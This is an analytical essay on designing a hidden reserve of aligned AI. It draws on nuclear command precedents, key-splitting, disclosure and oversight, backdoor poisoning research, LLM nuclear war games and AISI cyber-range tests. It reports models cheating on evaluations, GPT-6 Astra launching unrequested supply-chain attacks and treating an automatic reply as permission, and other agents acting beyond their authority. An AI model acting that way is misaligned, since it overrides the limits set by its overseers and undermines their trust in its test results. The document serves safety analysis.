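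A president can also authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let the armed forces use them if there was clearly no time to get a decision from him or a successor. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's. Delegation protects against an attack on the chain of command at almost no cost, while a communications network that could survive every kind of attack would be prohibitively expensive, even if engineers could build one. But a commander who may have to act after the president's death can't depend on a code from the president, so he must already have everything he needs to give a valid order. He can therefore also make an unauthorized order look valid.

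Commanders may interpret their authority broadly, too. General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. An opponent who knows that such people can launch has more to fear in a crisis. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that delegating launch authority early in a crisis endangers stability. Standing instructions can also be wrong for the war that occurs. In 1968 an American plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of them.

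Britain doesn't use coded locks on its submarines. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on this system, explains in *United Kingdom: Nuclear Weapon Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that each new Prime Minister writes a letter to each submarine captain, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. Since the captain might have to act on the letter alone, each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. According to Forces News, the letter is kept in a safe inside another safe and, as far as outsiders know, gives one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or go under American or Australian command.

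Delays and procedures provide much of the protection that a lock would. The missiles have no targets in peacetime and are at several days' notice to fire. A captain who suspects that the government no longer exists must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. In 1983, the process for an earlier class of submarine could begin after clear evidence of a nuclear attack, or after four hours without any British naval communications.

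The Soviet Union divided the decision to launch nuclear missiles into steps. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The national leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. Leaders could therefore send it on an uncertain warning and wait for confirmation, usually from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The designers' standard was that an unauthorized launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

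The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to work even if the leadership died. It used special missiles to carry the launch order directly to the silos. After a preliminary command, a reserve command post could issue the order if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. According to Podvig, someone in the chain of command would still have had to decide, because the automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed in the 1980s lacked support and never went into operation. Popular accounts call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and often describe it as automatic.

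This caution mattered because warnings could be wrong. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If he had reported it as real, the leadership might have sent the preliminary command, but the usual procedure would still have been to wait for explosions.

### Starting an AI reserve

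People could lock an AI reserve by encrypting the model's weights and splitting the key among several officials, so that a chosen number of them must combine their shares to start it. Suppose there are seven officials, each with a 60% chance of being alive and reachable after an attack and a 5% chance of having been coerced or deceived by the attacker. If any one official can start the reserve, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is available to do so, but a 30% chance that the attacker controls at least one share. If three must agree, there is a 90% chance that enough officials are available and a 0.4% chance that the attacker controls enough shares. If five must agree, the attacker has almost no chance of starting the reserve, but the chance that enough officials are available falls to 42%.

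Three looks like a good compromise, provided that the officials fail independently. A flaw in the devices that hold the shares could make several fail together. An AI might also imitate an official's voice and face well enough to deceive the other six. British procedure offers some protection against impersonation because two authenticated operators handle the Prime Minister's order at every stage, and two officers other than the captain check it on the submarine. An AI reserve could likewise rely on codes and in-person meetings, and never accept a familiar voice as proof of identity.

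Deciding what counts as an attack is harder. A nuclear explosion is difficult to fake or miss, while the start of a cyberattack may look like an ordinary network failure. Suppose a real attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would set off the reserve's alarm 95% of the time. Suppose also that a year without an attack has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Only 16% of alarms would then be real. If staff waited a day and checked in person, and this eliminated nine out of ten false alarms, 66% of the remaining alarms would be real.

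Winnefeld (2019) argues that everyone would be safer if the United States replaced its ability to launch while under attack with an option to delay retaliation. A reserve meant for retaliation or rebuilding can usually wait a day, but one meant to protect networks during an attack may lose most of them if it waits that long.

Loss of contact with the government is a particularly risky signal to rely on, because an attacker can cause it by cutting a few cables. This would bring the reserve out of hiding if it starts whenever contact is lost, or keep it switched off if it can start only after a message from the government. One way to reduce both risks is to let the staff take small, reversible steps on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for any step that could do serious harm. Feaver and Geers similarly find delegation much easier to justify for defensive weapons, because those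 have little time to work and their unauthorized use would probably do less damage. The table applies this approach to a reserve.

| Step | Evidence required | Who may order it | If national leaders are out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the model on isolated computers | A warning or loss of contact | Two members of staff together | Staff may proceed |
| Help repair local water or power | Damage that staff have seen for themselves | Staff and the owner of the service | Staff may proceed |
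| Connect to outside networks | Several independent signs of an attack | Three of the seven officials | Any three who survive |
| Attack another system | Good evidence of who attacked and from where | National leaders | Not allowed |

The arrangement in the last row weakens deterrence somewhat, because an attacker that disabled the leadership would escape retaliation. A government that wanted to keep the threat could write instructions like Britain's letters, for staff to open if everyone above them was gone. These would be safer on paper than in the model's own instructions, because an attacker that stole a copy of the model could study how it would respond. One of the four British options lets a submarine captain use his own judgment. Here that discretion would have to belong to the people at the site, because an AI that exercised it with nobody in charge would no longer be under human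 control.

Feaver and Geers warn that if authority passes automatically down a chain of command, broken communication links could leave a country with "multiple presidents." A dispersed reserve could have this problem at every site. Two groups of officials, each believing the other dead, might give copies of the same model conflicting orders, such as to shut down a regional power grid and to restart it. When contact returned, each copy would need a prearranged way to tell whose orders counted. An attacker could exploit this by restoring contact selectively or posing as the returning government.

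### Switched off or always running

A reserve that stays off until people start it is easier to hide and can't act on a false alarm before anyone notices. But people may not know whether it still works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of work on secret weapons, Holmes (2020) points out that a completely hidden system is likely to perform badly, and might not work at all, if its users never practice with it under realistic conditions.

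Testing helps, but each test may reveal the site through deliveries, power use or network traffic. Suppose a switched-off site has a 2% chance each month of developing a fault that only a test would find, and each test has a 0.5% chance of revealing the site. With yearly tests, the site would be out of order about 11% of the time on average, and the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 5%. Monthly tests would cut the time out of order to about 1% but raise the chance of exposure to about 45%. Testing every three months would give about 3% and 18%. A planner who knew these probabilities could choose a sensible interval, but if an AI learned to recognize such tests, the true chance of exposure would be far higher than estimated.

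A reserve that runs continuously avoids most hidden faults, and its operators learn how the model behaves. It can also notice an attack early and start defending people immediately. However, it offers many more opportunities for theft, detection and mistakes. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of taking a seriously harmful step that nobody had authorized, the chance of at least one such step within ten years would be about 31%. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, wants the modernization of American nuclear command to put more emphasis on control and on avoiding accidents and unwise use. This emphasis is at least as justified for a system that can make its own plans.

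Britain's submarines suggest an intermediate arrangement. The crew is always on duty and listening for messages, while the missiles are untargeted and need days' notice to fire. Gower says that a submarine would break radio silence only if it could no longer carry out its main task, and that the command system must therefore never require a reply. An AI reserve could have staff who listen at all times and practice on an ordinary model at another location, while the reserve's own model stays encrypted. This would suit a reserve meant for rebuilding. Network defense has to run all the time anyway, so it would need a separate system that people could see and inspect.

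### What to reveal

A reserve can deter only an opponent that believes it exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet machine that will destroy all life after an attack deters nobody because the Soviet government hasn't announced it yet. Perimeter, a real Soviet system, was also kept secret at first. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats a *Wired* account that the system came online in 1985 and became an open secret only in 1993. Podvig reports that one idea in the 1980s was to tell the adversary whenever the automatic mode was active, which would have discouraged a strike on the leadership.

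Perimeter may have been useful even as a secret. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two former Soviet insiders told *Wired* that it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too soon in a crisis. If leaders knew that retaliation would happen even after their own deaths, they could wait to see whether an alarm was real. This account relies on the memories of people who worked on such systems, but it is consistent with Schelling's argument that a force able to survive need not react to the first alarm. A hidden AI reserve could likewise calm the people who know about it, although an AI that didn't know about it would still expect a hasty shutdown.

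Revealing a secret capability can destroy it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. Claiming to have a secret capability without revealing it is safer, but an opponent may not believe the claim.

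Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the capability isn't unique, so that losing it would do less harm, and if the opponent will probably be slow or unable to respond. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted radio messages to show that Soviet officials were lying. It had other ways to listen, and changing the codes and habits of the whole Soviet air defense force would have been slow and expensive. But it reportedly kept secret a program for disrupting Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. Their main test is one long study of Cold War submarine hunting, so the evidence covers a rivalry between two governments and may not carry over to an AI that can respond within hours.

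These conditions call for treating different facts about a reserve differently. The list of sites should stay secret, because it is irreplaceable and an attacker could use it at once. The government could more safely announce the reserve's existence, purpose and rough size, since an opponent can't do much with those facts alone. Still, the announcement might prompt a search. Suppose an AI that doesn't know about the reserve has a 50% chance of attacking, and the reserve has an 80% chance of surviving an attack. The chance of losing the reserve is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If an announcement cuts the chance of attack to 20% but the search cuts the chance of survival to 60%, the chance of loss falls to 8%. If the search cuts the chance of survival below 50%, however, the announcement makes loss more likely.

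States often disclose what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe an apparently successful American effort in the 1980s to convince Soviet intelligence that stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false technical details. Holmes likewise recommends revealing the ability and concealing the technical data. Britain went further in 2008 by making its last-resort procedure public. A potential attacker now knows about the Prime Minister's letters but not what they say, so, according to Gower, it can never rule out that they order retaliation.

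A government could do something similar with an AI reserve by letting outside experts watch a copy of the model restore a disconnected power network at an ordinary test site. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number calculated from the file, and later use it to prove that it had that exact file when it published the fingerprint. Neither would prove that working copies exist at hidden sites. An opponent might dismiss the demonstration as a bluff and would still get a chance to study the model's methods. False technical details, like those about stealth, would also deceive allies and the government's own safety researchers unless someone told them the truth.

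### Who inspects a secret system

Secrecy makes it harder to notice that a model has become dangerous. Outside researchers can't test a hidden model, journalists can't report on it, and the operators may have strong reasons to keep problems to themselves. Governments have had similar difficulties with secret weapons. Green and Long write that even in classified American war games, many participants lack access to the most secret programs. They have to trust that the weapons exist and will work, and one wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust." The few officials who can see every program in the Defense Department may not have access to those of the intelligence agencies, and they are usually too busy to examine the programs closely.

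Green and Long recommend one committee for all such programs, with full-time staff who have broad access. A hidden AI reserve would need something like this, including people who could test the model and order a shutdown without asking the operators. However, each added inspector is another person who might talk or give in to threats. If each person with access has an independent 0.5% chance per year of revealing the sites, a group of 20 has about a 10% chance of a leak in a year, and a group of 200 has a 63% chance. But most inspectors may not need to know where the sites are. They could test a copy of the model in a separate laboratory, while a much smaller team checked that the hidden sites held the same file.

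For decades, the US Navy has employed people to look for weaknesses in its own hidden submarine force. Michael McHugh, a Navy captain, describes a submarine security program with one division for detection by sound, another for other methods of detection and a third for operational habits that might give a submarine away. The program uses laboratory research and tests at sea, and develops countermeasures when it finds a threat. An AI reserve could have a similar team that tried to find the sites and break into them. The team would also have to attack the model, for instance by trying to persuade it to disobey its operators, because a model, unlike a submarine, could develop goals of its own. AI agents acted outside their authority in 2026, so a government could hardly ask the public to assume that a hidden AI wouldn't do the same.

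Even a sound reserve could alarm people who discovered it. Podvig writes that the United States interpreted Soviet missile modernization in the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, although the Soviet Union could not carry out such a strike and had no plan to. When the Soviet government promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, many people outside the country didn't believe it. A rival state that found an unexplained cluster of AI chips would have even less evidence of its purpose. It might conclude that the cluster was a secret bid for dominance or a refuge built by a rogue AI, and it might attack in either case.

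A government could tell its rivals in advance that it had a reserve and agree on a private channel through which they could ask about a suspicious site. Each question would reveal what the asker had found, and an honest answer might confirm a location. A government that refused to answer would raise suspicion, and one that routinely explained away secret sites could protect a real rogue AI. The government's own police and network defenders would also struggle to tell a reserve from a rogue AI if they found a site and nobody with the necessary clearance was available to identify it.

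### Checking the stored model

Digital fingerprints can show whether someone has altered a stored model. A standard method computes a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. Staff can recalculate the fingerprint before starting the model and compare it with a record made when the file was stored. The record has to be somewhere an attacker can't change it, such as printed copies in several safes. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, but an attacker that steals the signing key can sign a corrupted one. The computer that does the comparison also has to be trustworthy, since malicious software could display a match whatever the file contained.

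A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the fingerprint. If the model already had a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a signal sets off), the file would still pass every check. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This was true however much clean text the models had also learned from. If it is also true of larger models and more harmful behavior, an attacker without access to the developer's computers could plant a backdoor by putting the documents on public websites and waiting for someone to collect them as training data.

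Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor if the testers don't know the signal. Suppose the signal is a sequence of five items from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and a laboratory that tried a billion every second would need about ten million years to try them all. Researchers can look for unusual patterns inside the model instead, but failing to find any doesn't prove that the model is safe.

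Choosing an older model might help. A model trained before any AI could plan such an attack is much less likely to contain a backdoor planted by an unaligned AI, though a hostile government could have planted one. Its owners could partly make up for its age by giving it new tools and reference material after storage, but they would have to check those too, because an attacker could hide the signal in a manual the model was certain to read.

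## Experiments: first-strike games and tests of AI attack skill

Researchers have tested parts of the argument for a reserve of aligned AI, but nobody has built one and let an unaligned system attack it. Economists and psychologists have paid people to play games in which a frightened player can strike first, and other researchers have had language models act as the leaders of nuclear powers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how well models break into simulated networks, which bears on whether an AI could disarm people through software alone.

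### Striking first for money

Schelling's householder and burglar may shoot each other although neither wants a fight. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) tested whether real people behave this way. Pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and in any round a player could "deactivate" the other. The deactivated player lost all earnings so far, earned much less afterwards and could no longer deactivate the attacker, so attacking was also a way to protect oneself.

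Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it in their opponents and acted to protect themselves. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which neither player had any incentive to attack. A "significant proportion" of participants, though not necessarily a majority, attacked anyway, merely because the other player might attack them. Simunovic emphasizes in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that staying passive clearly paid better. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a further experiment with 176 participants. An attack cost the attacker a little and the victim much more, so either spite or fear could have motivated it. Of the two, only fear led to attacks. In both experiments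 people attacked members of their own group as readily as outsiders, but the groups were arbitrary ones created for the experiment.

Even a slight suspicion can make such an attack look sensible. Suppose that an attack costs the attacker $1 and the victim $10, and that whoever attacks first disables the other. A player who thinks the other will attack with probability *q* expects to lose 10*q* dollars by waiting, so attacking looks better once *q* exceeds 10%. If more than a tenth of players attack out of fear, the fear becomes justified, and even a calm player who knows the figures should attack. If players can put most of their money out of reach, so that an attack takes only $2, the threshold rises to 50%. These sums are invented, but people with a survivable reserve would be in a similar position to the players in the second case.

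Factors other than trust also changed how often people attacked. In later experiments with the preemptive strike game, players struck more often when they ran a higher risk of attack. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied a game between a rising player and a declining one. The rising player makes an offer, the declining player accepts it or fights, and the odds then shift toward the rising player before a second round. There were fewer wars when the shift was small and when the rising player could make binding commitments. Communication and repeated meetings also reduced fighting. High costs of fighting almost eliminated it, depending on the rising player's first offer.

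An unaligned AI that watches people build a reserve is in much the same position as the declining player, and so are people who watch an AI grow more capable. But several of the conditions that kept the peace in these games would be hard to arrange. An AI in hiding has no record of repeated dealings with people, and people would have little reason to believe its promises.

The first-strike game also leaves out the feature that matters most here, the victim's ability to retaliate, so it shows how people behave without a second-strike capacity. A more direct test of a reserve would let some victims retaliate and vary how many could. The players risked only money and faced human opponents, so the results are some evidence of how readily people might attack an AI they feared, but almost none of how readily an AI would attack people.

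### Language models as nuclear leaders

Experiments with language models come closer to answering the second question. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US-China crisis. In most of this early work, the models made single decisions or faced simple payoffs, so they had no chance to build a reputation or learn about an opponent.

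In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used longer games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

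Threats seldom made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18% of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would carry them out. This is discouraging for a retaliatory reserve, which would have no such record before its first use.

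Despite these figures, the threats may still have had an effect, because the models might have de-escalated even less often without them. Many of the threats also aimed to make an opponent stop something it was already doing, which is harder than discouraging an attack that hasn't begun, as a reserve is meant to do. Payne compared models, opponents and deadlines, but not vulnerable and survivable arsenals, so his results can't show whether a survivable force would have kept the models from striking first.

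One of his scenarios did involve fear of a first strike. In that scenario, Claude wrote on the fourth turn of its game against Gemini that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In its game against GPT-5.2, Gemini had deliberately chosen all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, and it was the only model in the tournament to choose it deliberately.

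Deadlines had a large effect, especially on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models, and its median peak escalation was 175 on Payne's scale, where 125 marks nuclear signaling, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median rose to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

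In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. An unaligned AI could also face deadlines, such as a planned shutdown, a retraining date or the day when people finish building a reserve. If it reacted as GPT-5.2 did, a long record of restraint would be poor evidence of what it would do as the date approached. But Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, so some of the change in behavior may come from those differences. Only 12 games had a deadline.

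Accidents also made matters worse. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. An AI could likewise treat a technical fault in a human-run reserve as a deliberate attack.

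There are good reasons not to read these games as forecasts. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial," with fictional states and set conditions for victory. The models received descriptions of the leaders they played, one of whom was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. One scenario included a sentence saying that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited it as a reason to press its advantage. When a model follows such a script, its choices may reflect the script and the Cold War literature in its training data more than what it would do on its own initiative.

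The models also had nothing at stake, since they could lose a fictional country and play again. A system with goals of its own might be far more cautious about a fight that could destroy it, or less cautious if many copies of it could survive. It would also not be playing a head of state with a population to protect. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that an AI would share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and it shows that one model's behavior is a poor guide to another's.

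### Breaking into simulated networks

Willingness to strike first matters less if an AI can't carry out the attack. AISI tests this ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. That version was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

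Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement well. If both versions were equally good and succeeded in nine of their 20 combined attempts, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The Last Ones was also an easy target. AISI has since described it as a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had built a route through it.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test from December 2026, in which the model had to gain administrative control of a research network. The test used Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in, and security experts reviewed the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range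 and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The table gives the results on both ranges.

| Range and date | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
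| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

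Several features of the test favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff or defending AI to respond to an intrusion. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. Real companies usually rely on cloud services that Zero Energy lacked, so success against Zero Energy may not carry over to them.

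In other ways, the test may understate what the models can do. AISI suggests that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

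The evidence on the strongest defenses is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security firm's tests of the model on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did much better than an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite." OpenAI nonetheless concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, after an investigation in which the model gained full control of a hardened operating system. Both findings can be right, because a model can succeed in one difficult attack without yet being able to do so reliably.

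Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut through the test software, its score will overstate how well it would attack a real network. But a reserve's own software might contain similar shortcuts.

The speed of progress may be the most worrying result for anyone planning a reserve. AI systems succeeded in three of ten attempts on a weak network and, eight months later, in all twelve attempts on a much stronger one. A hidden site that avoids network connections would miss security updates. The computers in Zero Energy had no updates from September 2026 or later, and a reserve switched off for two years would be much further behind when its staff first connected it. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any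 assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Zero Energy measured skill at an attack that AISI had asked for. AISI had earlier tested whether models would attack targets outside their instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in September 2026. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software before other organizations install it, so one success can reach many of them. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. All runs were simulated, so no real software was at risk.

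In a further test, AISI explicitly told the model that it could attack only the local systems listed in its instructions. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. In a reserve whose staff must approve each serious step, a request for permission protects people only if somebody reads it and the model accepts a refusal.

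AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have been less restrained than usual because it assumed nothing was real, or more restrained because it suspected a test. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. There was some evidence for this, since agents had already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of AISI's routine cyber tests.

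These runs are some evidence that a model can exceed its authority while pursuing an assigned task. They are much weaker evidence that it would try to disarm people, which would require a goal of its own and a plan extending well beyond the task. The motive may make little difference to a reserve, though, because a corrupted update could disable every site whether the AI responsible was pursuing power or only a better score.

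### From one network to many sites

A disarming attack would have to disable many defended sites before people could respond, and none of AISI's results measure that. The 12 runs on Zero Energy were all attempts on the same network, so they show how reliably a model can defeat one design. This makes them most relevant to a reserve whose sites are copies of each other. If the sites have different designs, 12 successes against one are much weaker evidence that a model could defeat the others.

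Even a perfect score leaves a model's true success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row. If that model attacked ten differently built sites, with an independent 78% chance against each, it would have only an 8% chance of taking all ten. At 95% per site the chance would be 60%, and the model would need about 99% per site to have a 90% chance of taking them all. These figures leave out common-mode failures.

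An attacker would also find it hard to take control of every site at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the same network took from about five hours to well over 15, so an attacker working on ten sites would control some long before others. Acting at each site as soon as it was ready would warn the rest, so it might instead wait until it controlled them all. If it had to wait ten hours at each of ten sites, with a 2% chance of discovery per site per hour, it would have only a 13% chance of going unnoticed. The 2% is an assumption that Zero Energy can't check, because nobody was there to notice an intrusion.

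An attacker would also have to reach the sites and then keep them out of action. Gaining administrative control of a network does not by itself destroy its chips. Staff might have the system running again within days if they cut the connection and restored it from clean backups. This would be less likely if the attacker had also reached the backups, or had used its control to damage equipment or turn the chips to its own purposes.

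Cost is unlikely to stop such an attack. At $168 per run, 1,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, about 1% of what Wohlstetter thought a single missile might cost in 1958. With enough computing power, the attacker could make all 1,000 attempts at once. Each new site that an attacker could reach over a network would cost the defender far more than an attempt to break into it would cost the attacker.

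AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of the next version of Zero Energy and to start models both inside and outside the network. This should show how much the accidental head start helped them. A closer test of a reserve would put an AI defender and a human team at each of several sites with different designs, then count how many sites still worked after a week of attacks.

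## Attacks on data centers and networks in 2026

No laboratory has run a test like that, but in 2026 armies attacked working data centers with drones, and AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations. Reports of the damage give some idea of what survives an attack, how long repairs take, and how quickly people notice an intrusion by AI, though the companies and armies that made the reports often had reasons to play down or exaggerate the damage.

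### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Early on March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, but Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) left open whether it had targeted Amazon's buildings deliberately. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that the attack damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that in some cases the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

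AWS has 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones, and each zone has one or more data centers. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that fast links can connect them. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said Amazon can usually lose one data center without much trouble, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity to handle the workload. In the Emirates, the drones badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, although some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

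Amazon's early notices on Bahrain, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces, predicted that recovery would take many hours, and then at least a day. By April 30 the estimate was several months. By then a second zone in Bahrain had also failed, which took the whole region offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, attributes that failure to another round of Iranian drones.

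On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that some customer data was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the Emirates lost data that customers had kept only in one of the three zones, and Bahrain lost everything that customers had kept only in that region. Amazon said that most customers had moved or had recovered from copies elsewhere, but it did not say how many had lost data. It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised another report on Bahrain in early 2027. Sentivel's tracker still showed a major outage in both regions in November.

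The customers in Bahrain were lucky that the two zones failed a month apart. Amazon began advising them to leave when the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed in April, after which it was too late to leave. In September, MongoDB, a database company that runs its customers' systems on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases in Bahrain could no longer be changed, moved or restored from backups there. If both zones had failed on the first night, customers would have had only the copies they had already made. An attacker that wanted to disarm people would have good reason to disable both zones at once.

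Spare zones protect much better against accidents than against war, because accidents seldom hit several zones at once and a war can. Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

Fire would be an additional problem for a hidden site. Amazon's engineers had to work with local authorities, repair cooling and power systems, and check that the buildings were safe before restoring electricity. Staff at a hidden site could call the fire brigade and reveal its location, or fight the fire themselves and perhaps lose the chips.

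### Yandex and Sberbank

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers in the autumn. From September 23, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukraine responded in October by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine, taxi, map and email services, and a large cloud business. Within four days, Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's five or six data centers (reports differ on the total). A few days later, they hit a site that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

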